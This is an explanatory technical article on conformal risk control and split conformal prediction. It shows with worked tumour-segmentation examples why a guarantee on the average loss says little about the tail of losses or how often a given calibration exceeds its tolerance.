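# Why controlling the expected loss of a calibrated predictor does not control the tail of its losses

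## What does it mean to calibrate a predictor to an average loss?

Conformal risk control (CRC) is a statistical method for adjusting a trained machine-learning model so that its average loss on new cases stays at or below a limit the user chooses. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. These techniques treat the model as a black box, assume nothing about its quality or the distribution of the data, and give guarantees that hold at any sample size. Conformal prediction originally dealt with one kind of error, a prediction that misses the truth. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended it to any bounded loss that shrinks as the model becomes more cautious.

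The guarantee covers only the average loss, which can stay below the limit even when some calibrations go wrong and some cases have very large losses.

### A model that marks tumours

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each pixel in an image of the gut a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the pixel belongs to a tumour. Doctors need a marked region, so a second step marks every pixel whose score is at least 1 − λ, where λ is the threshold. At λ = 0.3 it marks only pixels that score 0.7 or more, and at λ = 1 it marks the whole image. A higher threshold makes the predictor more cautious, because it leaves less tumour unmarked but marks more healthy tissue.

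The loss on one image is the fraction of true tumour pixels that the marked region misses, so the largest possible loss, written B, is 1 here. Raising λ only adds pixels to the region, so it never increases the loss on an image. Healthy tissue inside the region does not add to the loss, so λ = 1 would give a loss of 0 but a region too large to be useful. The aim is to find the smallest λ that keeps the loss acceptable.

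The hospital picks a tolerance α, the highest average loss it will accept. It also sets aside a calibration set of n images that were not used in training and on which experts have outlined the tumour. It computes one value of the threshold, λ̂, from the losses on these images and uses that value for every future patient. The deployed risk, R(λ̂), is the mean loss over all future images with the threshold at λ̂.

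The example comes from the 2022 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who calibrated PraNet, a neural network that outlines polyps. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned PraNet to account for the later calibration step, which reduced the share of healthy pixels marked as polyp by 23 to 42 per cent on average, under the same guarantee. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) mentions three-dimensional scans of lesions as another use for such calibration.

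Calibration is informative about future patients only if they resemble the calibration patients. The simplest assumption is that all the images, past and future, are independent draws from one population. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) starts from a weaker condition, exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability distribution. Ten images drawn at random without replacement from an archive of fifty are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes which images remain. Images that come first from an old scanner and then from a new one are usually not exchangeable, because an image's position in the sequence carries information about the image.

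### When the loss is 0 or 1

Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, covers the case where the loss takes only two values. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains it with a classifier that gives each possible label of a photograph a probability. The user wants a set of plausible labels rather than a single guess, and the loss is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 if it contains it. Each calibration photograph gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label, so a high score means a bad mistake. For a threshold λ, the set contains every label that would score λ or less, so the loss is 1 exactly when the true label's score is above λ.

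The method sets λ̂ at the calibration score with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine photographs and a tolerance of 0.2, that is the eighth smallest score. If the new photograph and these nine are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth. It lies above λ̂ only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has probability 2/10, equal to the tolerance. This probability does not depend on the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier produces high scores, and therefore a high λ̂ and large, uninformative sets, but those sets still miss the true label only one time in five.

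Counting ranks does not work for a region that misses 30 per cent of a tumour. The hospital could count every omission above some cut-off as a failure, but that changes the question. Angelopoulos and colleagues also note in their 2022 paper that one cannot in general turn control of a loss into control of coverage.

### The rule, worked by hand

CRC puts the sum of the losses in place of the count of misses. Write L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) for the losses on the calibration images at threshold λ. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

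(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and falls back on the largest available λ if none qualifies. This is ordinary tuning on held-out data with one imaginary image added, an image on which the predictor does as badly as it possibly can. For losses of 0 and 1 the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. With nine photographs and α = 0.2, the number of misses plus one may be at most 2, so one miss is allowable, and the smallest threshold with at most one miss is the eighth smallest score.

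The table gives invented losses for nine tumour images at four thresholds. A fifth setting, λ = 1, is always available and has zero loss.

| Calibration image | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
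| 7 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 3.20 | 1.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Plain mean (sum / 9) | 0.356 | 0.189 | 0.106 | 0.028 |
| CRC figure ((sum + 1) / 10) | 0.420 | 0.270 | 0.195 | 0.125 |

With α = 0.2, someone who tuned by the plain mean would stop at λ = 0.5, where the mean is 0.189. The CRC figure at that threshold is 0.27, which is too high. At λ = 0.7 the CRC figure is 0.195, so λ̂ = 0.7. The prediction for image 6 still misses half the tumour at this setting, but the setting satisfies the rule because the rule depends only on the sum of the losses.

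Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same rule as tuning to a slightly stricter target, where the plain mean must not exceed α − (B − α)/n. For the nine images, this lowers the target from 0.2 to 0.111. With 1000 images and a tolerance of 0.1, the target falls only to 0.0991.

The calibration set also has a minimum size. Even if every calibration loss is zero, the CRC figure is still B/(n+1), so no threshold can qualify unless n is at least B/α − 1. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) states this condition for this kind of model. At a tolerance of 0.1, nine images are enough only if the predictor misses nothing on any of them. At 0.01, the hospital needs at least 99 images.

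### Why the average stays below the tolerance

The proof compares λ̂ with λ*, the smallest λ at which the plain mean of the losses over all n + 1 images is at most α. Nobody can compute λ* in practice, because it depends on the losses on the next patient's image, which are not yet known. In the example, suppose the tenth image has losses of 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0 at the four thresholds. At λ = 0.5 the ten losses sum to 2.00 and their mean is exactly 0.2, so λ* = 0.5.

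First, λ* is never above λ̂. CRC uses B in place of the tenth loss, which is at most B, so any threshold that passes the CRC test also passes the test with the real tenth loss. In the example, λ̂ is 0.7 and λ* is 0.5.

The threshold λ* depends on the ten images but not on their order, because reordering the losses does not change their mean. If we know the ten images but not which one is the new patient's, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one. The expected loss on the new image at λ* is therefore the mean of the ten losses at λ*, which is at most α by the definition of λ*. (Each loss is assumed to be continuous from the right in λ, which ensures that the smallest threshold itself meets this bound.) The same argument would fail for λ̂, because λ̂ is computed from only nine of the images and so does not treat all ten alike.

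Since λ̂ is at least λ* and the loss never rises with λ, the new patient's loss at λ̂ is no greater than at λ*. Its expectation is therefore also at most α. This bound holds for every possible collection of ten images, so it also holds on average over collections, which completes the proof.

Each assumption is needed. If the images come independently from different populations, the expected loss may exceed α. In the 2022 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the excess by B times the sum, over the n calibration images, of the total variation distance between each image's distribution and the new patient's. This distance measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Small differences add up across the images. With 1000 calibration images, B = 1 and α = 0.1, a distance of 0.0001 for each image raises the bound on the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.2.

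Without monotonicity the rule can fail completely, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. Suppose the loss on each case is decided at each of very many thresholds by an independent toss of a biased coin that nearly always gives the maximum loss, B. With enough thresholds, the calibration losses will be small at one of them by chance. The rule picks the first such threshold, but the new case's loss there is independent of the calibration losses, so it is almost certainly B. The expected loss can therefore be arbitrarily close to B. One repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one. This restores monotonicity but makes the rule much more cautious when the original loss fluctuates widely between thresholds.

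*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the CRC proof into two parts. The first shows that monotone losses make the choice of threshold stable, meaning that leaving one case out of the calculation does not raise the average loss on the left-out cases. The second shows that a stable choice controls the risk, even if the losses are not monotone. For arbitrary bounded losses on a finite grid of thresholds with one safe setting, plain tuning on n independent draws then exceeds the tolerance on average by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. This result is weaker than CRC's, which allows no excess.

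### How close the average comes to the tolerance

CRC is mostly not far too cautious, although the guarantee would allow it to be. If the images are independent draws, the losses are never negative, and any threshold fixed in advance has zero probability of being a point where a loss drops suddenly, then the expected loss lies between α − 2B/(n+1) and α.

The margin has two parts, each of size B/(n+1). One comes from assuming that the unseen image has the maximum loss B, when its true loss may be zero. The other arises because the loss on one image may drop from B to 0 at a single value of λ. The mean loss can then jump from just above the target to well below it, and no threshold gives a value in between. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in the 2022 paper that both parts are necessary in general, by constructing losses whose expected value is below α by almost 2B/(n+1). When every loss is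 either 0 or 1, a margin of 1/(n+1) is enough.

With nine images and a tolerance of 0.2, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative. With 1000 images and a tolerance of 0.1, it is about 0.098. The polyp experiment used these latter values, and its mean loss over repeated random splits of the data was 0.0987. The narrow gap between the lower bound and the tolerance is reassuring if the concern is marking too much healthy tissue, but it also means that the method leaves almost no safety margin. The deployed risk varies from one calibration set to the next, and its average is within 0.002 of the tolerance. Unless the variation is similarly small, some calibration sets must give a deployed risk above the tolerance.

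The remaining slack is not always negligible, especially for small calibration sets. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to use it. E-closure is a principle for testing many hypotheses at once, based on e-values, which are nonnegative statistics whose expectation is at most one when the hypothesis is true. In CRC, the loss on the new case divided by α serves as the e-value. If its expectation is below one, the tolerance permits more risk than the method uses.

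We can measure this on the ten tumour images by treating each in turn as the new patient's, running CRC on the other nine, and adding up the ten losses on the left-out images. Bai and Ramdas prove that a calibration method that ignores the order of its data, as CRC does, has the average guarantee for every exchangeable distribution if and only if this total never exceeds (n + 1)α, whatever the n + 1 cases are. Here the limit is 2.0. CRC picks λ = 0.7 in seven of the ten runs and λ = 0.9 in the other three, and the total is 1.05, which leaves 0.95 of the limit unused.

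Their procedure, recertification, divides the unused amount equally among the cases, which gives 0.095 each in this example. It then lowers the threshold as far as it can without raising the loss on any possible new case by more than its share. Because the true new image is unknown, the calculation has to cover every image that might turn up and recompute the unused amount for each. On a coarse grid like the one in the table, it may well find no lower threshold that meets this condition.

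The result is never more cautious than CRC on any calibration set, and repeating the procedure can bring further gains. The paper's toy example has two types of observation, one with loss 1 − λ and one with half that loss. The calibration set has two observations, and the tolerance is 1/2. If both observations are of the milder type, CRC picks λ = 1/2. A variant from *Conformal Risk Training*, which replaces B with the largest possible loss at each λ, lowers this to 1/4. One round of recertification gives 1/5, and repeating it indefinitely gives 1/8.

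On real data the improvement was moderate. Bai and Ramdas calibrated an image classifier on 50 pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard 100-class image collection, with a tolerance of 15 per cent. The classifier could answer with one class, a group of five, or all 100. The mean loss was 14.21 per cent with CRC and 14.95 per cent after 500 rounds of recertification, while the average answer shrank by 17.2 per cent, from 10.77 labels to 8.92. The computing time per test image rose from 0.003 to about 138 milliseconds. Recertification gives the same guarantee on the average loss as CRC, so it gains precision by using the margin CRC left between the mean loss and the tolerance.

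### What the expectation averages over

In symbols, the guarantee is E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α, where Lₙ₊₁ is the loss on the new case. Both the new case and the threshold λ̂ are random, because the threshold depends on which calibration images were drawn. Angelopoulos states that the expectation is over all n + 1 data points. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) interprets a guarantee of the same type in the usual way, in terms of repeating both calibration and testing many times. For the hospital, one repetition would mean collecting nine newly outlined images, computing λ̂, marking one new patient's tumour, recording the loss, and discarding the threshold. Over many repetitions, the recorded losses average at most α.

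A hospital calibrates once and then marks thousands of images with the same λ̂. If the images are independent draws, one can split the expectation into two stages. The inner stage holds the calibration set fixed and averages over future patients, which gives the deployed risk R(λ̂). The outer stage averages R(λ̂) over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. CRC bounds only this outer average, E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α, which is what "average guarantee" means from here on. The hospital's own long-run loss, however, is R(λ̂) for the single calibration set it has. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues warns that, in the extreme case for split conformal prediction, an unusual batch of calibration data can produce sets that miss the truth on nearly all future cases. R(λ̂) is itself an average, so a deployed risk of 0.1 may come from a small omission on every image or from one tumour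 in ten that the model misses entirely.

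## What does a bound on the average say about large losses?

A hospital that relies on an average guarantee can be unlucky in two ways. It can draw an unrepresentative calibration set, so that λ̂ is too low for every patient who follows. Even with a reasonable λ̂, the model can still miss a particular patient's tumour. The guarantee bounds the average loss over both the calibration draw and the patient, without separating the loss due to each.

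A deliberately silly procedure shows the difference. It ignores the calibration images and rolls a ten-sided die. If the die lands on one, the procedure marks nothing. Otherwise it marks the whole image. The loss is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so the expected loss is exactly 0.1, whatever the patients are like. If a hospital rolls the die for each patient, it misses about one tumour in ten. If each hospital instead rolls once, on the day of calibration, and keeps the result, about nine hospitals in ten never miss a tumour and the rest miss every one. Both versions have the average guarantee at a tolerance of 0.1, and a patient at a randomly chosen hospital runs the same risk under either.

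### Two spreads in one expectation

Write L(λ̂) for the loss on a new case. The two-stage average from the previous section is the law of total expectation:

E[L(λ̂)] = E[ E[L(λ̂) | calibration set] ] = E[R(λ̂)]

The mean merges the two stages into one number, but the variance of the loss splits into two visible parts:

Var(L(λ̂)) = E[ Var(L(λ̂) | calibration set) ] + Var(R(λ̂))

The first part is the spread of single losses across cases once λ̂ is fixed. The second is the spread of the deployed risk across calibration sets. In both versions of the die example, the total variance is 0.09. All of it is in the first part if the die is thrown for each patient, and in the second if it is thrown once. The guarantee on the average does not limit either part separately.

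This distinction has several names. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls a guarantee "unconditional" if it averages over everything and "training conditional" if it holds for most of the data sets one could have drawn. Vovk distinguishes eight such notions, according to which of the training data, the new input and its label they condition on, if any. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) calls control "marginal" if it averages over calibration sets and "sample-conditional" if it holds for most of them.

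### Which methods bound which tail

A method can bound either the mean loss over cases or some measure of the largest losses. Its bound can hold either on average over calibration sets or with a chosen probability over them. Split conformal prediction and CRC bound the mean loss over cases, on average over calibration sets.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduces RCPS, a method in which the user picks a failure probability δ as well as a tolerance α. The deployed risk, still a mean over cases, is then at most α for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. Learn Then Test, a related method, gives the same kind of guarantee without requiring the loss to fall as the threshold rises.

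Angelopoulos and colleagues show that CRC can also limit how often the loss exceeds a cut-off, if one replaces each loss with 1 when it is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.25 and a 20 per cent limit on the probability of exceeding it, at most one of the nine tumour images in the worked example may have a loss above 0.25. Two images do at λ = 0.5, and only image 6 does at λ = 0.7, so λ̂ = 0.7. *Three versions of risk-controlling prediction sets* (2023), a blog post, gets the same guarantee by finding, for each calibration case, the smallest threshold that brings its loss down to the cut-off, and then ranking these thresholds as split conformal prediction ranks its scores. *Conformal Risk Training* covers a wider family of risk measures, the optimized certainty equivalents (OCE), but its guarantee still averages over calibration sets. This family includes the conditional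 value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst given fraction of cases.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses the ordered calibration losses to bound the whole distribution of future losses at once, with probability 1 − δ. That bound also limits the distribution's quantiles and the mean of its upper tail. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the answers that human raters find most toxic, and its guarantee holds in the limit of many calibration prompts. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) combines the OCE measures with the upper confidence bounds of RCPS.

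| | Average over calibration sets | Probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean loss over cases** | Split conformal prediction; CRC | RCPS; Learn Then Test |
| **Tail of the losses over cases** | CRC with a cut-off loss; conformal OCE risk control | Quantile Risk Control; conformal distortion risk control (Chen and colleagues); OCE-RCPS (Huang and colleagues) |

Of the methods in the table, RCPS is closest to the one in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025). Both bound the mean loss over cases with a chosen probability, but Snell and Griffiths use a Bayesian probability given the observed calibration losses.

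The right-hand column needs a stronger assumption. MAPIE is a software library that implements CRC, RCPS and Learn Then Test. Its documentation page *Getting started with risk control* lists exchangeable data as sufficient for CRC, but says the other two require independent draws from one distribution. The page introduces risk control in general as keeping a risk below a level "with high probability", and only further down says that CRC's guarantee is on the expectation. A user who read only the introduction would wrongly believe that CRC's guarantee holds with high probability.

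At the same tolerance, the average guarantee in the left-hand column and the high-probability guarantee in the right-hand column do not imply each other. Suppose a method's deployed risk is 0.1 for 90 per cent of calibration sets and 1 for the rest. The method satisfies the high-probability guarantee with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, but its mean risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, nearly twice what the average guarantee allows.

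### What the average does imply

An average guarantee does limit large losses, through Markov's inequality. Take any level t above zero. Replace every loss of at least t by t, and every smaller loss by 0. No loss has gone up, so the new mean, which is t times P(L(λ̂) ≥ t), cannot be above the old one, which is at most α. Dividing by t gives

P(L(λ̂) ≥ t) ≤ α / t

With α = 0.1, at most 50 per cent of losses reach 0.2, at most 20 per cent reach 0.5, and at most 10 per cent reach 1. When t ≤ α, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the inequality is uninformative. The argument requires nonnegative losses. The CRC theorem does not, but a fraction of missed pixels is never negative.

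These percentages refer to pairs of a calibration set and a case, because the expectation covers both. They do not describe the patients of one hospital. For those, the numerator has to be the hospital's own deployed risk, which may be well above α and which nobody knows exactly. What one can do is apply the inequality to the deployed risk itself:

P(R(λ̂) ≥ t) ≤ α / t

By Markov's inequality, when α = 0.1, at most 20 per cent of calibration sets produce a deployed risk of 0.5 or more. Applying the inequality to patients' losses as well shows that the share of calibration sets for which at least a fraction u of patients have a loss of t or more is at most α/(tu). For t = u = 0.5, this is 40 per cent. The average guarantee therefore allows two hospitals in five to miss at least half the tumour in half of their patients, if the others miss nothing.

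These limits are weak, as the nine tumour images show. On this calibration set, ordinary CRC with a tolerance of 0.2 and the version with a cut-off at 0.25 both chose λ̂ = 0.7. The version with the cut-off guarantees that the next loss exceeds 0.25 with probability at most 0.2. For ordinary CRC, Markov's inequality gives at most 0.8, because ordinary CRC controls only the sum of the losses, and very different sets of losses can have the same sum.

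Markov's inequality gives the best bound possible from the mean alone. If the loss equals t with probability α/t and is otherwise 0, its mean is α and the inequality holds with equality. A tighter bound has to use other information, such as the cut-off losses above or how a particular method picks its threshold.

### Equal means over cases

If the loss is the fraction of tumour pixels missed, a deployed risk of 0.1 fits both a predictor that misses a tenth of every tumour and one that misses one tumour in ten entirely and marks the rest in full. With the first, the doctor always sees most of the tumour and can probably work out the remainder. With the second, one patient in ten goes home with nothing marked on the image. A screening programme would want to know which predictor it has, but the average loss is the same for both.

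Vovk remarks that if a predictor errs for 10 per cent of men and 0 per cent of women, both men and women can be unhappy with calling 5 per cent the probability of error. That figure is half the error rate for men. It overstates the rate for women, and this may have made their predictions less precise than they could have been.

The loss on a single image can itself be an average that hides serious errors. The system in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* leaves a predicted outline unchanged and warns a human reviewer about pixels that may be wrongly marked. The loss on an image is the share of wrong pixels that carry no warning. A single threshold calibrated on photographs of skin lesions met its overall target, as did another calibrated on breast ultrasound images. But among images with errors away from the predicted outline, the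 warnings missed on average 31.8 per cent of those errors for skin and 36.4 per cent for breast. Most wrong pixels lie in thin bands along the outline, so a threshold can meet the target mainly by covering these bands. The distant errors include whole missed parts of a lesion, and a reviewer who follows the outline will not come across them. Calibrating separate thresholds for pixels near the outline and pixels away from it reduced the missed shares to 19.3 and 20.9 per cent, while the mean area under warning grew by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points.

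Requiring an exact guarantee for each patient, rather than for the population, does not avoid the problem. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. In Vovk's version of the result, a classifier's label sets must contain the truth with probability 90 per cent for every possible input, whatever the distribution. Then, for almost any input whose exact features have zero probability of occurring, each label, right or wrong, must be in the set with probability at least 90 per cent. With 100 labels, the set has an expected size of at least 90, which makes it useless. A distribution-free guarantee must therefore average over some group of cases. The remaining questions are how large that group should be and whether to control the mean or the tail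 of its losses.

### Equal means over calibrations

The same contrast exists between calibration sets. Suppose a calibration procedure has a deployed risk of 0.101 for 99 per cent of calibration sets and 0.001 for the rest. Its mean risk is 0.99 × 0.101 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1, so it has the average guarantee at 0.1, yet it exceeds that tolerance 99 per cent of the time. A second procedure, which yields a perfect predictor for 90 per cent of calibration sets and a useless one, with risk 1, for the rest, also has a mean risk of 0.1 but exceeds the tolerance only 10 per cent of the time.

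Most hospitals would surely prefer the procedure that fails 99 times in 100, since it exceeds the tolerance by only a thousandth. Ranking by exceedance frequency favors the all-or-nothing procedure instead, because the frequency doesn't depend on the size of the failures. For the same reason, the all-or-nothing procedure satisfies a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.1, while the other procedure does not. Anyone who reports an exceedance frequency should therefore also report how far above the tolerance the risk tends to go.

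The all-or-nothing case appears in the literature as the standard worst case. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, use it to explain why an average guarantee on coverage may disappoint, and then prove that some established methods can come close to it. One is full conformal prediction, which uses all the data both to train the model and to calibrate it, and refits the model for every candidate answer. For any sample size n of at least 2, and any distribution in which no exact input has positive probability, they construct a training algorithm for which the miss rate is at least 1 − 1/n² with probability at least

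α − 6√(log n / n)

At α = 0.1 and n = 1000 this expression is negative, so the theorem is uninformative. With a million examples it is about 0.078, so nearly eight training sets in a hundred give prediction sets that almost never contain the truth, even though the average guarantee holds. The proof uses an artificial training algorithm, but Bian and Barber also found highly variable miss rates in simulations with ordinary linear regression, when there were about as many variables as examples and small changes in the data greatly changed the fitted model.

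Liang and Barber (2023) later confirmed that this instability matters. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* shows that full conformal prediction avoids the worst case if removing or replacing a certain number of training examples barely changes the model's predictions. This condition is hard to check for a large modern model, and Liang and Barber cite a proof that no assumption-free test can certify stability with much more power than guessing.

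Split conformal prediction avoids total failure without any such condition, because it trains the model on separate data and uses the calibration set to determine only one number. Vovk proved that, for independent draws, the method's miss rate exceeds α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) with probability at most δ. With 1000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, a miss rate above 0.159 has probability at most one in a thousand. This rules out the all-or-nothing procedure but not the one with risk 0.101 in 99 per cent of draws, because the bound barely restricts excesses as small as 0.001.

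### How much "no guarantee on the tail" concedes

Huang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that controlling only the expected risk "provides no guarantee on the tail behavior of the risk distribution". On polyp images, they calibrated the CVaR of the missed fraction to an average of at most 0.2, but it exceeded 0.2 in 35 per cent of 1000 trials. That supports their practical point, but their conclusion is slightly too strong if taken literally. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 0.2 can reach 0.4 in at most half of all calibrations and 0.8 in at most a quarter. An average guarantee gives no assurance about the tail beyond this weak bound.

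In practice, a bound on the average risk does not limit how often the deployed risk exceeds α. The fraction of calibration sets for which it does cannot be exactly 1, because the mean would then exceed α, but it can be any value below 1. When α = 0.1, Markov's inequality allows a risk of 0.101 or more in up to 99.01 per cent of calibrations, and the example with 99 per cent comes close to this maximum. The maximum is lower for CRC because of how it computes λ̂, not because of its average guarantee. If we know only that a procedure has an average guarantee at 0.1, we therefore cannot rule out that nearly every hospital using it has a risk above 0.1.

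## How often does a predictor calibrated on average exceed its tolerance?

Split conformal prediction exceeds its tolerance much less often than an average guarantee alone would allow, and we can calculate exactly how often. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population and that the scores are continuous, so that no two tie, but it assumes nothing about the classifier's quality. At a tolerance of 0.1, the frequency is a little under one half for most realistic calibration set sizes.

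### The law of the miss rate

When every loss is 0 or 1, the deployed risk is the miss rate, the share of future cases whose prediction set leaves out the true answer. To find its distribution, we replace each calibration score with its percentile, the share of the whole population with a score no higher. A randomly drawn case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the population's ranking, so the percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

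Split conformal prediction sets λ̂ at the calibration score of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. If that score has percentile U, a share U of future cases will score no higher, and the miss rate is 1 − U. The miss rate exceeds a level t exactly when U is below 1 − t. For that, at least k of the n calibration percentiles must be below 1 − t, so at most n − k can be above it. Each percentile is above 1 − t with probability t, which gives

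P(R(λ̂) > t) = P(Bin(n, t) ≤ n − k)

where Bin(n, t) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability t. Vovk proved the result in this binomial form in 2012. Differentiating it gives a density proportional to tⁿ⁻ᵏ(1−t)ᵏ⁻¹, so the miss rate follows the Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. If α(n+1) is a whole number, the mean of this distribution is α and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2).

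At t = α, the formula gives the probability that unusually few calibration cases score above the ideal threshold, at which the true miss rate is exactly α. When that happens, the classifier looks better than it is, and calibration produces too high a miss rate. In the earlier example with nine photographs and a tolerance of 0.2, an average of 1.8 photographs score above the ideal threshold. The miss rate exceeds 0.2 if none or only one does, which has probability 0.134 + 0.302 = 0.436. It exceeds 0.4, twice the tolerance, with probability 0.07.

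Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that ties between scores can only lower the probability of exceeding a given miss rate, so the formula becomes an upper limit if scores can tie.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration cases and a target miss rate of 0.1. The mean miss rate is 3/31, or about 0.097, but the rate has a probability of about 0.15 of exceeding 0.15 and about 0.04 of exceeding 0.20.

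### An older result about tolerance regions

The mathematics is much older than conformal prediction. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to use a sample to compute limits that contain a chosen share of a population, without knowing the population's distribution. Statisticians call the range between such limits a tolerance region.

The n measurements cut the population into n + 1 pieces: one below the smallest measurement, one above the largest, and one in each gap between neighbours. The pieces' shares of the population are random and all have the same distribution, with mean 1/(n + 1). The total share in any j of the pieces follows the Beta distribution with parameters j and n + 1 − j. John Tukey extended the theory in 1947 and 1948 and, as Snell and Griffiths recount, called the pieces "statistically equivalent blocks". A split conformal predictor misses the cases in the top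 n + 1 − k pieces, so its miss rate has the Beta distribution derived above. Vovk's 2012 paper deduces its results from this classical theory in an appendix.

Machine learning took the distinction between average and high-probability guarantees from older work on tolerance regions. One kind of tolerance region contains the stated share of the population on average over samples, and the other contains at least that share with a stated probability. *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012) describes split conformal predictors as "expectation tolerance regions", the first kind, and adds that they are also of the second kind for suitable choices of the share and the probability.

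### What more calibration data changes

The table applies the formula at a tolerance of 0.1. The sample sizes make α(n+1) a whole number, so the mean miss rate is exactly 0.1 in every row.

| Calibration cases | Distribution of the miss rate | Standard deviation | Exceedance frequency | Mean miss rate when above 0.1 | Probability of a miss rate above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.090 | 38.7% | 0.190 | 23.2% |
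| 99 | Beta(10, 90) | 0.030 | 46.4% | 0.126 | 6.0% |
| 999 | Beta(100, 900) | 0.0095 | 48.9% | 0.108 | 0.0001% |
| 9,999 | Beta(1000, 9000) | 0.0030 | 49.6% | 0.102 | negligible |

With 99 calibration cases, the probability that the predictor exceeds its tolerance is P(Bin(99, 0.1) ≤ 9). The predictor exceeds its tolerance when nine or fewer cases fall above the ideal threshold. The expected number is 9.9, so a count slightly below average is enough. With 999 cases, the probability is P(Bin(999, 0.1) ≤ 99), and the expected number is 99.9.

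More calibration data therefore makes the excess smaller but not rarer. With a hundred times as many cases, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about ten, while the exceedance frequency rises slightly. When α is below one half, the Beta distribution is skewed, and a few very bad calibrations pull the mean above the median, so fewer than half of calibrations exceed the mean. As n grows, the distribution becomes more symmetric, so the frequency rises toward one half.

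The tolerance is exceeded less often with 9 calibration cases than with 9,999, but large excesses are more common. With 9 cases, nearly a quarter of calibrations have a miss rate above 0.15, while practically none do with 9,999. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes because coverage is then typically between 0.88 and 0.92. By the exact law, it falls in that range for about 96.5 per cent of calibration sets.

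The exact law is also much tighter than Vovk's simple inequality from the previous section. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, only one calibration in a thousand has a miss rate above about 0.131, whereas the inequality's limit is 0.159.

Rounding matters when α(n+1) is not a whole number. With 108 cases, the mean miss rate is 10/109, or 0.092, and the exceedance frequency is 35 per cent. With 109 cases, the mean is 0.1 and the frequency is 47 per cent. The increase comes from rounding, which lowers the mean slightly below the tolerance with 108 cases but not with 109, and does not mean the method got worse. This small change in the mean had a larger effect on the frequency than a hundredfold increase in the amount of data.

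### When the draws are not independent

Ramos and colleagues study how the distribution changes when the assumptions fail. They distinguish dependence within the calibration set from a difference between the calibration cases and future ones. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 990 images, ten nearly identical ones from each of 99 patients. If the ten scores from each patient are the same, the miss rate for new patients follows Beta(10, 90), as it would with 99 independent images. Its standard deviation is 0.030, but a hospital that treated all 990 images as independent would expect about 0.0095.

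A change in the future cases alters the miss rate at each threshold. If a new scanner doubled every miss rate, a hospital that had calibrated on 99 independent images would exceed a tolerance of 0.1 whenever its original miss rate was above 0.05. The probability of this is about 97 per cent.

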